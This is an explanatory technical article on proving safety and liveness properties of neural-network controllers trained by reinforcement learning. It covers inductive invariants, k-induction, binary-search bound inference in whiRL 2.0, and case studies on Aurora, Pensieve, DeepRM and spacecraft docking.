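# Semi-automated invariant inference for proving properties of deep reinforcement learning systems

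## Neural policies in a loop, and what an inductive invariant proves

Semi-automated invariant inference is a method for proving that a system controlled by a neural network never enters a state its designers consider unacceptable. The network is trained by deep reinforcement learning. During training, it chooses actions, a reward signal scores the results, and an algorithm adjusts the network's weights to raise the total score. The trained network is a policy, a function that maps each observed state to an action. An invariant is a condition that is true in every state the system can reach. An inductive invariant reduces a claim about unlimited running time to a claim about one step. The method is semi-automated because a person provides part of the invariant, or does part of the search for it, and software does the rest.

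Most tools for checking neural networks deal with one decision at a time. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) classes only three of the methods it tabulates as multi-step. Checking single decisions is not enough for a policy, because it acts repeatedly and each action helps determine the next input. A policy that is robust at every individual step can still end in a crash as small errors accumulate. Simulation finds many such failures but cannot rule them out, because it covers a finite number of runs of finite length, while a controller may have infinitely many possible starting points and no planned end.

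### The policy and its environment as one system

A proof about the loop needs a mathematical description of both the policy and its environment. The policy is already a mathematical function. The environment model describes how the state changes after an action, and it may allow several outcomes for the same action. Together, the policy and the environment model form a transition system, which consists of a set of states, a subset of initial states, and a relation that specifies the allowed steps from one state to the next. A run is a sequence of states that begins in an initial state and follows allowed steps.

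One real example is Aurora, a congestion controller that decides how fast a computer should send data over the internet. *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) models Aurora's state as a window of statistics on delay and loss after its ten most recent rate changes. The policy reads the window and raises, holds or lowers the rate. A new set of statistics then enters the window, and the oldest set drops out. Aurora's neural network is deterministic, but one state can have many successors because the internet can respond to the same action in many ways.

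Zhou and Tripakis (2023), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, write a step of the loop as two conditions that must both hold. The first is that the action a equals f(s), the network's output on state s. The second is that the environment allows the next state s′, given s and a. Substituting f(s) for a eliminates the action and leaves a relation between s and s′.

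A system with a single number as its state has all of these parts and is small enough to check by hand. Call the number x, and picture it as a cart's distance from the middle of a track. The policy is

π(x) = −0.5x + 3·ReLU(x − 1.5),

where ReLU(z) is z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, a very common building block of neural networks. The next state is

x′ = x + π(x) + w,

where w is a disturbance that can take any value between −0.5 and 0.5. Runs start anywhere in |x| ≤ 0.5, and the system is safe while |x| ≤ 2. Up to x = 1.5 the ReLU term is zero and the policy behaves sensibly, halving the distance at each step before the disturbance arrives. Beyond 1.5 the ReLU term switches on and drives the cart outward. Training can leave a flaw like that in a region it seldom visits.

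### Safety, liveness and reachable states

A safety property requires that no bad state ever occurs, while a liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. Amir and colleagues give an example of each for Aurora. When network conditions are excellent, the policy should never lower the sending rate (safety), and if conditions stay excellent, it should eventually raise the rate (liveness). A finite run can show that a safety property is violated, but only an infinite run can violate a liveness property, because the good event could still happen after any finite wait.

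The cart can satisfy a safety property and still violate a liveness property. It never leaves |x| ≤ 2, as shown below, but it may not keep returning to |x| ≤ 0.5. If it starts at 0.5 and the disturbance is always 0.5, it moves to 0.75, then 0.875, then 0.9375, and approaches 1 without ever returning. Invariants prove safety, but proving liveness requires a further argument that the system cannot delay the good event forever. One way to get that argument is k-induction, which examines k consecutive steps together.

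A state is reachable if some run arrives at it. For the cart, |x| is at most 0.75 after one step, 0.875 after two, and 1 − 0.5^(t+1) after t steps, so the reachable states fill the open interval from −1 to 1. None of them is bad, and none is in the flawed region above 1.5.

An invariant is any condition that holds in every reachable state, so |x| < 1, |x| ≤ 1.2 and |x| ≤ 2 are all invariants of the cart. This definition is hard to use in a proof because it requires knowing the reachable states, and nobody can write those down for a system with thirty inputs and a neural network in the loop. One can compute an over-approximation step by step, which is a set that contains every reachable state and perhaps some unreachable ones. Marzari and colleagues point out that the excess grows with the number of steps.

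### Three conditions on a single set

An inductive invariant avoids the computation of reachable states altogether. It is a set of states, or equivalently a condition that picks them out, with two properties that concern only the start and a single step. To prove safety it must have a third. Padon, McMillan and colleagues, in *Ivy*, a paper on a tool for verifying distributed protocols, name the three initiation, consecution and safety:

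1. Initiation: every initial state is inside the set.
2. Consecution: every allowed step that starts inside the set also ends inside it.
3. Safety: no bad state is inside the set.

In symbols, these are Init ⇒ Inv, Inv ∧ Next ⇒ Inv′, and Inv ⇒ Safe, where Inv′ is Inv applied to the next state.

Together, the three conditions prove that no run, however long, reaches a bad state. Take any run s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. By initiation, s₀ is inside the set. By consecution, if some sᵢ is inside, then sᵢ₊₁ is inside too. So every state of the run is inside the set, and by the safety condition none of them is bad.

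The natural first candidate is the safe set, which for the cart is |x| ≤ 2. It satisfies initiation and safety but fails consecution. At x = 2 the policy outputs −1 + 1.5 = 0.5, and with w = 0.5 the next state is 2 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 3. A step like this, which starts inside a proposed set and ends outside it, is a counterexample to induction. It shows that the set is not inductive, but the system may still be safe, as it is here because the cart never reaches x = 2. Consecution applies to every state in the set, reachable or not, so checking it requires no knowledge of the reachable states, but a true invariant can fail the check.

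The set |x| ≤ 1.2 contains all the initial states and no bad ones. In this set the ReLU term is zero, so the next state is 0.5x + w, whose absolute value is at most 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1. Every step from the set therefore ends inside it, and the cart is safe for all time. The flaw above 1.5 doesn't affect the proof, because the set contains no states that large.

With more than one variable, the repair is often to constrain a quantity that the safety property leaves out. *Understanding IC3*, Bradley's account of an algorithm for checking hardware designs, uses a program that starts with x = 1 and y = 1 and then repeatedly adds x to y and 1 to x. The property y ≥ 1 always holds, but it is not inductive, because a step from x = −1, y = 1 gives y = 0. Adding the condition x ≥ 0 makes the pair inductive. If the loop instead replaces both x and y with their sum, neither condition is inductive alone,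 but the two together still are. The same problem arises with a physical controller whenever the system can be in a safe position but moving at a dangerous speed.

These proofs apply to the environment model, which may not match the real world. Marzari and colleagues list this among the field's open problems, since most methods assume that the dynamics are known or accurately approximated. For example, software reads its sensors at intervals, but a physical machine also moves between readings. Song, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Toward AI Trustworthiness*, therefore enlarge the invariant by a bound on how far the machine can stray between two readings, and require that the enlarged set contain no bad state.

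### The network verifier's query

Checking consecution for the cart took one line of arithmetic, but for a network with many neurons it requires a network verifier, a program that decides or bounds what a neural network can output on a whole set of inputs. Amir and colleagues define a query as a network N, a precondition P on its input and a postcondition Q on its output. The verifier searches for an input x₀ such that both P(x₀) and Q(N(x₀)) are true.

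The user writes Q as the negation of the behaviour they want, so the verifier searches for a violation. SAT (satisfiable) means that a violating input exists, and the verifier returns one. UNSAT, the desired result, means that no input allowed by P violates the requirement.

What matters is which requirement the user negates. Suppose someone checks that the cart's policy never outputs an action larger than 1 in size anywhere in the safe set. The precondition is |x| ≤ 2, the negated postcondition is |π(x)| > 1, and the result is UNSAT. The policy passes, and it still sends the cart from 2 to 3. To check consecution, the query has to include the movement of the cart. So let N be the map from x to x + π(x), which is the policy with one extra linear connection. The disturbance can add at most 0.5 in either direction, so the next state is certain to stay within 1.2 exactly when |x + π(x)| ≤ 0.7.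 The query for the candidate |x| ≤ 1.2 is then:

- precondition: |x| ≤ 1.2
- negated postcondition: |x + π(x)| > 0.7

The result is UNSAT because |x + π(x)| never exceeds 0.6 there. For the whole safe set, the numbers become 2 and 1.5, and the result is SAT. One violating input is x = 2, where x + π(x) is 2.5, so w = 0.5 makes the next state 3.

Song and colleagues do the same for larger systems. They treat the policy and the physics together as one network that maps the current state to the next, and use the verifier α,β-CROWN to test whether every state in a box has its successor in the same box. If so, by induction, a system that starts in the box stays there, because each successor can be treated as a new starting state.

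Their verifier has a third possible result, "unknown", which is neither a proof nor a counterexample. The cart shows how this result can arise. Many verifiers gain speed by over-approximating the outputs. The crudest version bounds x and π(x) separately. On |x| ≤ 1.2, x lies between −1.2 and 1.2 and π(x) between −0.6 and 0.6, so this method can only show that their sum lies between −1.8 and 1.8. That is far too loose to establish a bound of 0.7, even though the true bound is 0.6. The method ignores the fact that π(x) is negative whenever x is positive. Splitting the input range into twelve pieces of width 0.2 tightens the bounds enough: on the piece from 1 to 1.2, for example, the sum now lies between 0.4 and 0.7. Such splitting is a standard remedy, though the number of pieces can grow exponentially in the worst case.

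### Proposing, checking and repairing

A query determines whether a given set is inductive, but a person or tool must first propose the set. The set is only a candidate until a check succeeds, so the search for an invariant consists of proposing a candidate, checking it, and repairing it when the check fails. Discovering invariants automatically is typically undecidable, as *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (2020) notes, so tools commonly restrict the search to candidates of a fixed form.

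A failed candidate can be repaired by growing or shrinking it. Take the candidate |x| ≤ 0.9 for the cart. It contains the start and excludes the bad states, but from 0.9 a disturbance of 0.5 leads to 0.95, which is outside it. Since 0.9 is reachable, every correct invariant must include it, so the candidate has to grow. With |x| ≤ 2, the failing step started from an unreachable state, and the candidate had to shrink. *Data-Driven Inference of Representation Invariants* (2020), which deals with invariants for program modules, states the rule that after the repair, either both ends of the failing step satisfy the candidate or neither does. The choice between the two depends on whether the starting state is reachable, which nobody knows in advance.

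In Padon and colleagues' tool, a person makes this decision. The tool displays the failing step as a diagram. If the state could occur and reveals a mistake in the model or the safety property, the user corrects the mistake. If one of the proposed conditions is wrong, the user deletes it. If the state could never occur, the user adds a condition that excludes it, preferably along with many similar states. For a protocol that elects a leader among computers in a ring, three added conditions were enough.

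Software can also run the whole loop. In counterexample-guided synthesis, a learner proposes candidates and a verifier returns violations for it to learn from. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) describes a version in which the learner is a neural network trained on sampled states. Bad guesses from a learner or a person waste time but cannot produce a false proof, because only the verifier's result counts as proof. However, the verifier does not check whether the model and the safety property are themselves correct. Padon and colleagues at first forgot to state that every computer in the ring has a unique identifier, and their tool found a run that elected two leaders.

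So "semi-automated" covers several divisions of labour, and in each case it is worth asking what exactly the person contributed.

- The whole candidate. Zhou and Tripakis assume that someone has already written it down, and automate the check. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) the invariant comes with a proof about the physical system, and an UNSAT result from a network verifier carries the guarantee over to a particular network.
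- The outline. Users of whiRL 2.0, the tool of Amir and colleagues, name a property of the output and mark the input fields that matter, and the software searches for the numerical bound. *Inferring Inductive Invariants from Phase Structures* (2019) has the user describe the phases a protocol passes through, and an algorithm fills in what holds during each.
- A preference. In the work of Song and colleagues, experts say roughly where the invariant should be centred and how large it should be. Size has practical value, because the guarantee covers only runs that start inside the set.

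The main reason to keep a person involved is that automatic tools can fail. Schultz, Ashton and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive Safety Verification of Distributed Protocols by Inductive Proof Decomposition*, describe fully automatic tools as "all or nothing" because they leave no manual work when they succeed but give little help towards a manual proof when they fail. Their interactive method produced an invariant with 39 component conditions for a detailed model of Raft, a protocol that keeps copies of a database consistent. This took about three weeks of human effort, which they consider a good pace.

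Raft contains no neural network, and the comparison probably makes the neural case look easier than it is. An engineer can often tell whether a failing step in a protocol could arise, because it consists of computers, messages and votes, whereas a failing step for a neural policy is a list of real numbers. Aurora's are easier to interpret than most, since its thirty inputs are quantities that a network engineer already knows how to read. For a policy that takes raw camera pixels, it is hard to see what a person could contribute by looking at the counterexample.

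## Unrolling the policy: bounded checking and k-induction

When nobody can think of an invariant, the safe set itself can serve as the candidate. The software then checks k steps of the loop together instead of one, increasing k until it reaches an answer. This takes little ingenuity from the user, but each extra step enlarges the query. Bounded model checking uses the extra steps to find failures near the start of a run, while k-induction uses them to prove that no failure ever happens.

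### Bounded model checking: k copies from the start

Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems*, built the first version of whiRL around bounded model checking. For a chosen k, the tool searches for states s₁ to sₖ that satisfy

Init(s₁) ∧ Next(s₁, s₂) ∧ … ∧ Next(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ (Bad(s₁) ∨ … ∨ Bad(sₖ)).

A solution is a run that begins in an initial state, follows allowed steps and reaches a bad state. SAT therefore means that the property fails, and the verifier returns the whole run. UNSAT means that no run has a bad state among its first k states.

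To fit the run into a network verifier's query, whiRL places k copies of the policy side by side and treats them as one network with k times as many inputs. The precondition requires the first copy's inputs to form an initial state, and each later copy's inputs to follow from the state and action before it. The postcondition requires at least one state to be bad. The user writes these conditions, which most verifiers accept only if they are linear or piecewise linear. If the true environment is too complicated to describe this way, the user can write a looser Next that allows every real step and some impossible ones. An UNSAT result is still sound, but a SAT result may describe a run that could never occur.

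For the cart, the answer is UNSAT for every k, because its reachable states never leave the interval from −1 to 1. Running the check with k = 1,000 would prove that the cart is safe for 999 steps, but not that it is safe at the thousandth.

### k-induction: k copies from anywhere

k-induction drops the requirement that the run begin in an initial state. The verifier searches for k safe states in a row, starting anywhere, followed by a bad one:

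Safe(s₁) ∧ … ∧ Safe(sₖ) ∧ Next(s₁, s₂) ∧ … ∧ Next(sₖ, sₖ₊₁) ∧ Bad(sₖ₊₁).

A proof needs both an UNSAT result for this query and a base case. As Yang, Zheng and Chen (2024) explain in *Verification and Interpretation-Driven Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework*, the base case is the bounded check for the same k. To see why these suffice, suppose some run reaches a bad state, and take the first one. The base case shows that it is not among the first k states, so at least k safe states come directly before it. But the UNSAT result rules out a bad state directly after k safe states, so no run can reach one. With k = 1, the method is the ordinary consecution check applied to the safe set.

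Increasing k helps when a dangerous state is hard to reach from other states. Suppose a system starts in state A and stays there, while state B leads to the bad state C and no state leads to B. With k = 1, the step from B to C is a counterexample to induction. With k = 2, a counterexample would need a safe state before B. None exists, so the proof succeeds without anyone having to identify B as unreachable.

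Since nobody knows beforehand whether a property holds, whiRL 2.0 alternates between the two methods. Amir and colleagues start it at k = 1:

1. Run the bounded check. If the result is SAT, report the failure and stop.
2. Otherwise run the k-induction query. If the result is UNSAT, report a proof and stop.
3. Otherwise add 1 to k and repeat, until time runs out.

### Why no k is large enough for the cart

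On the cart, this loop would run until the time limit. The bounded check never finds a failure because there is none, and the k-induction query never succeeds because it has a counterexample for every k. At x = 2, the policy's action and the cart's position add up to 2.5, so a disturbance of w = −0.5 brings the cart back to exactly 2. The cart can stay safely at 2 for any number of steps before w = 0.5 moves it to 3, which is unsafe.

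k-induction fails even without the disturbance, which only makes the failure easier to see. At x = 1.8, the policy outputs −0.9 + 0.9 = 0, so an undisturbed cart stays put. Slightly above 1.8, the cart's distance from that point grows by a factor of 3.5 at each step, so for any k, a cart that starts close enough to 1.8 takes more than k steps to pass 2. Forbidding repeated states, a common refinement of k-induction, doesn't help, because this run never repeats one. The problem extends beyond these numbers, because any continuous policy, including any ReLU network, that pushes the cart inward at 1.5 and outward at 2 has a balance point somewhere in between.

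A stronger invariant rules out all of these runs. If the query may assume |x| ≤ 1.2 for every state, which the one-step check has already proved, k = 1 is enough. The invariant doesn't have to be precise. From |x| ≤ c, the cart can get no further than 0.5c + 0.5 when c is at most 1.5, and no further than 3.5c − 4 when c is a little larger, so every bound c from 1 to 1.6 is inductive. A person who supplies any number in that range saves the software an endless search. *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics* (2026) combines invariants and k-induction differently, applying k-induction to a trained function on states instead of to the safety property itself.

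### Proving that something good happens

Both methods have a version for liveness. In the bounded version, the verifier searches for a run that starts in an initial state, contains no good state, and returns to a state it has already visited. Such a run can repeat the loop forever. The search misses runs that avoid good states forever without revisiting any state, such as the cart's run as it creeps from 0.75 towards 1.

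The k-induction version has no initial state and no loop:

Next(s₁, s₂) ∧ … ∧ Next(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ ¬Good(s₁) ∧ … ∧ ¬Good(sₖ).

If this query is UNSAT, any k consecutive states include at least one good state, regardless of where the system starts. The proof needs no base case, and the result is stronger than plain liveness because it bounds how long the system can take to reach a good state.

The cart example shows how a larger k can help. We limit the states to |x| ≤ 1.5, which is inductive, and call a state good if |x| ≤ 1.05. The slowest return, with w = 0.5 throughout, passes through 1.5, 1.25, 1.125, 1.0625 and 1.03125. At most four states in a row can fail to be good, so the query is SAT up to k = 4 and UNSAT at k = 5. A cart that starts within 1.5 of the middle therefore gets within 1.05 in at most four steps. Without the invariant, the cart could stay at x = 2 and the query would be SAT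 for every k.

### Aurora: two proofs that did not survive

The best-known application of this method to a trained policy is Aurora, and it is a cautionary one. Aurora's thirty inputs are ten sets of three statistics:

- the latency gradient, which measures how fast delays are rising or falling
- the latency ratio, which is the current delay divided by the smallest delay so far
- the sending ratio, which is the rate at which packets leave divided by the rate at which they arrive

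The network has one hidden layer of 48 neurons and a single output. A positive output raises the sending rate and a negative one lowers it. The original Aurora used a smooth activation function that the verifier could not handle, so Eliyahu and colleagues replaced it with ReLU and retrained the network. The retrained network earned about the same reward as the original.

In the Aurora model, every state is also an initial state, because a congestion controller should recover from any situation. Every state is therefore reachable, so checking a safety property of single decisions requires only one copy of the network. For example, Aurora should lower its rate whenever packet loss is high. The tool found a violation of this property at k = 1, in which the output is 0 despite heavy, fluctuating loss.

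In 2021, Amir and colleagues reported proofs of two liveness properties. The first is that Aurora eventually raises its rate if conditions stay excellent (delays near their minimum and every sending ratio exactly 1). The solver returned UNSAT for the k-induction query at k = 2 within a few seconds. The second is that Aurora eventually lowers its rate under heavy loss on a link with little buffering, where delays are still low but packets are sent at least twice as fast as they arrive. The reported proof used k = 5 and took about 4.5 hours.

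Neither proof seems to hold. Eliyahu and colleagues had already found a loop at k = 2 in which Aurora, under excellent conditions, keeps lowering its rate until it reaches the minimum and stays there. Repeating the loop gives a violation of any length, so no k-induction query for the same policy and property could have been UNSAT. Yang and colleagues later checked Aurora with their own tool, Reinfier, and found both properties false. They attribute whiRL's error to an incorrect encoding of the property, and write that whiRL's developers confirmed a mistake in their papers. Reinfier did prove the weaker property that under excellent conditions Aurora does not hold its rate constant forever. The k = 2 proof may have proved this weaker property instead.

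If a formula accidentally excludes the runs that violate the property, the mistake is easy to miss because the verifier returns UNSAT, just as it would for a correct proof. A SAT result comes with a run that someone can replay to check it.

### Pensieve: a proof with one copy

Pensieve is a video-streaming policy whose network has 384 neurons. It chooses one of six resolutions for each four-second chunk, using 25 inputs such as recent download times and the seconds of video in the viewer's buffer. One input counts the chunks still to come, so no state repeats. Eliyahu and colleagues therefore searched for k unsatisfactory states in a row instead of a loop. When downloads were fast, they found violations for every k from 2 to 8. Pensieve fetched chunk after chunk at the lowest resolution, although the connection could have carried a higher one. When downloads were slow, Pensieve was supposed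 to avoid high resolutions, and they found no violation for any k up to 8. A query at k = 8 took roughly an hour.

Amir and colleagues turned the slow-download result into a proof with k = 1 in about 20 minutes. The proof assumes that each chunk takes between 4 and 15 seconds to download, the buffer holds exactly four seconds of video, and the previous chunk had the second-lowest resolution. The requirement is weaker than the description suggests, because the formula rules out only the highest resolution. Within these limits, the proof covers videos of any length, but it contains only one copy of the network, so it is a statement about single decisions.

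### What another copy costs

A ReLU neuron is either on or off, and in the worst case a verifier has to check every combination. A network with n neurons has up to 2ⁿ combinations, and k copies of it have up to 2ᵏⁿ. For Aurora, that is 2⁴⁸ for one copy and 2²⁴⁰ for five. Verifiers can rule out most combinations without examining them, but query time still grows quickly with k. When Eliyahu and colleagues searched for loops in which Aurora fails to lower its rate under heavy loss, the queries took seconds up to k = 3, minutes from 4 to 6, and hours at 7 and 8. From k = 9, they exceeded the 24-hour limit.

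whiRL 2.0 reduces the work with a sliding-window constraint on the inputs. Two consecutive Aurora states share nine of their ten sets of statistics. Amir and colleagues require the copies to agree on the shared part. Five unrelated copies would have 150 free inputs, but five overlapping windows have 30 for the first state and 3 for each of the other four, or 42 in all. The constraint also excludes impossible histories, which could otherwise appear as false counterexamples.

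A search for loops is even more constrained because the window must also repeat, so a loop of five states leaves only 15 free numbers. This probably explains much of the difference in running time: a loop search at k = 5 took minutes, while the k-induction query took 4.5 hours, even on the faster machine.

### Training a policy to suit its proof

If a property can't be proved for one policy, one can train another, but more training alone may not be enough. Eliyahu and colleagues ran their checks on Aurora throughout seven training episodes. The properties that held at the end already held after the first episode, and the others never held. They suspect the cause is the reward, which punishes some failures heavily but does little to discourage the rest.

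Yang and colleagues adjust the reward automatically. Their program, Reintrainer, alternates training with verification until it has proved every property, and when a proof fails, it measures the shortfall. Suppose the policy should output a positive number in certain states, but the verifier can only prove that the output exceeds −5. The program uses the gap of 5 to set the size of the penalties in the next round of training. They tested it on six standard control tasks, with properties such as not accelerating left when a car at the bottom of a valley is moving right at speed. Reintrainer's policies satisfied the property on all six tasks, while policies from ordinary training satisfied it on three. Reintrainer's average rewards were at least as high as those from ordinary training.

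People did the redesign in a spacecraft docking problem that Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024) describe in *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*. They developed the benchmark model with GE Aerospace Research and the US Air Force. One spacecraft, the deputy, has to reach another, the chief, which sits at the origin of a plane. The state consists of the deputy's position (x, y) and velocity (vₓ, vᵧ), and the policy sets the thrusts Fₓ and Fᵧ. The equations of motion are

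dvₓ/dt = 2n·vᵧ + 3n²·x + Fₓ/m
dvᵧ/dt = −2n·vₓ + Fᵧ/m,

where m is the deputy's mass of 12 kg and n = 0.001027 radians per second describes the orbit. The equations are linear, so the state after a fixed time is a linear function of the current state and the thrusts, which suits a network verifier. The liveness property is that the deputy eventually enters a square of side 0.7 metres around the chief. The safety property is a speed limit of 0.2 + 2n·d metres per second at distance d, so the deputy must slow down as it approaches.

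To prove liveness, one usually looks for a ranking function, a quantity that keeps falling and cannot fall forever. Distance is the obvious choice, and the team used the Manhattan distance D = |x| + |y| because it is piecewise linear, whereas straight-line distance contains a square root. They had also tried polar coordinates, in which distance is one of the variables, but the equations of motion became too nonlinear to verify.

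D does not always fall, because a deputy that is drifting away needs time to turn round. So they added V = |vₓ| + |vᵧ| and required that, k steps later, at least one of the two has dropped by more than a small amount ε:

D′ < D − ε or V′ < V − ε.

If D never fell from one step to the next, V would have to drop by more than ε again and again, which is impossible because V cannot go below zero. So at some point the deputy starts to move towards the chief.

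The original policy failed this check. In many regions the verifier found counterexamples for every k that the team tried. In one, the deputy began less than a metre from the chief and almost at rest, moved steadily away, and turned back only after many steps. Mandal and colleagues then changed the training in several ways:

- They based the distance reward on D. Each step now earns 2(2^(−D/5) + 2^(−D/0.5)) minus the value of the same expression one step earlier, so any reduction in D pays, and most of all near the chief.
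- They cut the starting radius from 150 metres to 5.
- They removed two inputs, the current speed and the speed limit, which they thought encouraged irregular paths.
- They shrank the two hidden layers from 256 neurons each to 20, and switched to ReLU.

The new policy flies almost straight at the chief from the same starting point. The team verified the condition for all positions within 25 metres of the chief along each axis and all velocities within 0.2 metres per second along each axis. They split this region into 25 parts and divided a part further whenever the verifier ran out of time, which produced 71 parts in total. The verifier returned UNSAT for every part, with k between 1 and 12 and a median of 3. The median time was 1.76 seconds and the longest was 4,296 seconds, or about 72 minutes. The parts near the chief were the hardest to verify.

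People supplied the ranking quantities, the either-or condition and a policy made to satisfy it, and the software found k and the subdivision. The proof does not show that the deputy eventually docks. A deputy could approach while gaining speed, then drift away while losing speed, and satisfy the condition for ever without arriving. Ruling this out requires a further property, that a deputy moving towards the chief keeps getting closer, which the team left to future work. The argument also reuses the condition at every later state, so the deputy must stay inside the region where the condition holds. The k-induction check does not establish this, but an inductive invariant would. The same group did prove both arrival and the speed limit with a different method, which trains a second network as a certificate alongside the policy.

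## Searching for a bound: the invariant finder of whiRL 2.0

k-induction can settle whether a property holds, but a plain "no" tells an engineer little. Eliyahu and colleagues had found that Aurora sometimes lowers its sending rate under excellent network conditions, where it never should. That leaves open whether the policy trims the rate slightly or slashes it. whiRL 2.0 has a further tool for such cases, which Amir and colleagues call semi-automated invariant inference. The user writes a property with one number left blank, and the software searches for the tightest value that makes the property true.

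### Halving the range

The user supplies an output property, such as "the sending rate goes down", and marks the input fields that matter. The software then uses one of two templates, either varying the bounds on the marked inputs while keeping the output property fixed, or varying a bound on the output while keeping the inputs fixed. Each trial value produces one query containing a single copy of the policy for Marabou, the network verifier behind whiRL 2.0.

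Binary search works here because the queries are monotone in the bound. An input that makes the output −0.4 or lower also makes it −0.3 or lower, so raising the bound can turn UNSAT into SAT but never the reverse. Widening an input range has the same effect, since the wide range contains every violation in the narrow one. A single threshold therefore separates UNSAT from SAT, and each query at the midpoint halves the interval that can contain the threshold.

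In the cart example, the search is for how strongly the policy can push the cart left when x is between 0 and 0.5. Each query tests whether π(x) ≤ b for some x in that range. The query is SAT at b = 0 because π(0) = 0. If the user is confident that the policy never outputs −1 or lower, the search starts with b between −1 and 0.

| Step | Trial value b | Answer | Tipping point lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
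| 1 | −0.5 | UNSAT | −0.5 and 0 |
| 2 | −0.25 | SAT, at x = 0.5 | −0.5 and −0.25 |
| 3 | −0.375 | UNSAT | −0.375 and −0.25 |
| 4 | −0.3125 | UNSAT | −0.3125 and −0.25 |

After four steps, the software returns −0.3125, the UNSAT end of the remaining range, because it has proved that the policy's output is always above this value for these x. The exact minimum is −0.25, and further steps would bring the proved bound as close to it as the user likes.

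### Two bounds for Aurora

The first Aurora search measures the mistake that Eliyahu and colleagues found. The user chooses a slack ε and a precision η. Conditions count as "excellent" when every latency gradient in the window lies between −ε and ε, every latency ratio lies between 1 and 1 + ε, and every sending ratio is exactly 1. As in the cart example, the search narrows a range of outputs, which starts as −M (a large negative number) to 0, until its ends are less than η apart. With M = 1 and η = 0.01, this takes seven queries after the initial one. The result is a number b such that Aurora's output always stays above b under excellent conditions. The search finishes within a few seconds.

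The second search fixes the output and varies an input bound. The user wants to know when Aurora fails to slow down despite packet loss. Latencies stay close to their minimum, as before, but the sending ratios can now lie anywhere between a lower bound L and an upper bound P that the user sets. These conditions describe heavy loss on a link with little buffering. The verifier checks whether the output can be 0 or higher. Raising L removes the milder cases, so at some point the result may switch from SAT to UNSAT. Beyond that point, Aurora always lowers its rate when all ten sending ratios lie between L and P. This search also takes seconds, but it locates L only to within 1.

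The published pseudocode for the second search assumes that L = P is an UNSAT case without checking it. If Aurora fails to slow down even at L = P, every query returns SAT, and the procedure still returns P as its bound. With P = 2, the smallest value allowed, the loop never runs, and the procedure returns 2 regardless of the policy. One more query at L = P would fix this. The first search makes the same unchecked assumption about −M, though an error there is unlikely if M is large enough.

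A person decides what counts as excellent or poor conditions, which output would be wrong, and which inputs to vary and how far. The software computes only one number, but an engineer can compare that number across policies, a use that a yes-or-no answer lacks.

### Agents with the same reward and different habits

Amir and colleagues made that comparison by training several Aurora agents on the same data until each earned about the same average reward as the original, then running the second search on each. They don't give numerical bounds, but they describe two patterns.

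For some agents, only the proportion between the highest and lowest sending ratios mattered, and every violation had a highest ratio at least twice the lowest. These agents slow down reliably under steady loss, however heavy, but can fail to do so when the loss fluctuates. For others, the absolute level mattered. One always lowers its rate when all sending ratios lie between 1 and some value M, but may not when they go slightly above M. Taken literally, this means the agent slows down when it should speed up, because the range includes the case where every ratio is 1 and the link is in perfect condition. It also means the agent may stop slowing down once the losses get worse.

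Average reward on the training links did not distinguish these agents. Two years later, Amir, Maayan and colleagues (2023) used this observation to develop a method for choosing between agents in *Verifying Generalization in Deep Learning*. They hypothesized that good policies behave similarly, while bad policies fail in different ways. For every pair of agents, a binary search finds the largest disagreement between their outputs anywhere in a chosen input range. The procedure then repeatedly discards the quarter of the agents that disagree most with the rest.

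For Aurora, the team started with 16 agents that all earned high rewards in training, where the initial sending rate was 0.3 to 1.5 times the link's capacity. In the new conditions, the initial rate could be up to 8 times capacity, and the links had small buffers. Only 7 of the 16 agents performed well in simulations of these conditions. The procedure discarded the other 9 without running a simulation, and the one agent it kept was the best of the 16. It is a cautious filter, since it also discarded six agents that performed well. When the team replaced the verifier with a gradient-based search for disagreements, which is faster but can miss the largest one, the procedure mostly selected agents that generalised badly. Agreement is only indirect evidence, because agents trained with the same method could make the same mistake.

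### Leaving inputs out: the scheduler that prefers job 2

whiRL 2.0 can also search for which inputs a property depends on, with the user doing the searching. The user names input fields to ignore, and the software lets them take any value in their range. This is an over-approximation, so when a SAT answer turns out to be a false alarm, the tool goes back to the full query. If a property of Aurora survives when the five oldest sets of statistics are free, for instance, then the policy's compliance depends only on the five most recent.

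The most informative result came from DeepRM, a policy that allocates a computing cluster's processors and memory to waiting jobs. The version that Amir and colleagues checked has 10 processors, 10 units of memory and a queue of five jobs. At each step it either schedules one of the five or waits. Small jobs need one processor and one memory unit for one time step, and large jobs need the entire cluster for 20 steps. The first version of whiRL had checked three properties:

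- With the cluster idle and a queue of small jobs, DeepRM should never prefer to wait. This held.
- With the cluster full and a queue of small jobs, it should prefer to wait. The tool found a counterexample.
- With the cluster full and a queue of large jobs, it should also prefer to wait. The tool found a counterexample here too.

Amir and colleagues then let the inputs that describe cluster use take any value. They proved within seconds that whenever the queue holds five identical jobs, DeepRM rates "schedule job 2" above "wait", however busy the cluster is. The policy is therefore biased towards the second place in the queue. The first property holds because of this bias, and the other two fail in every case they cover, not just at the counterexamples.

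A counterexample could not have established this, because it describes only one state. The stronger result came from proving the opposite of what the designers wanted, which required a person to look at two failures and guess that they had a common cause.

### Whether the bound is an invariant

Amir and colleagues define an invariant as a split of the states into two sets, with the initial states in the first, the bad states in the second, and no step leading from the first to the second. The last condition is consecution. But neither Aurora search encodes a step, because each query has only one copy of the policy, with no next state or environment model.

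This is valid for Aurora because every state in its model is an initial state. An UNSAT answer means that no state has both excellent conditions and an output of b or less, so the second set is empty and consecution holds trivially.

Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026) make the same argument for their own one-decision checks in *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*. If a property holds for every input in a range, it holds regardless of how the system reached any of those inputs.

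Zhou and Tripakis describe the method less generously, as a heuristic for simple invariants that can check "a weaker condition" than inductiveness because of special traits of networking systems. Both descriptions are right. A bound that holds in every state is an inductive invariant. But the search never proves that a system stays within a range, which is the hard part of most safety proofs.

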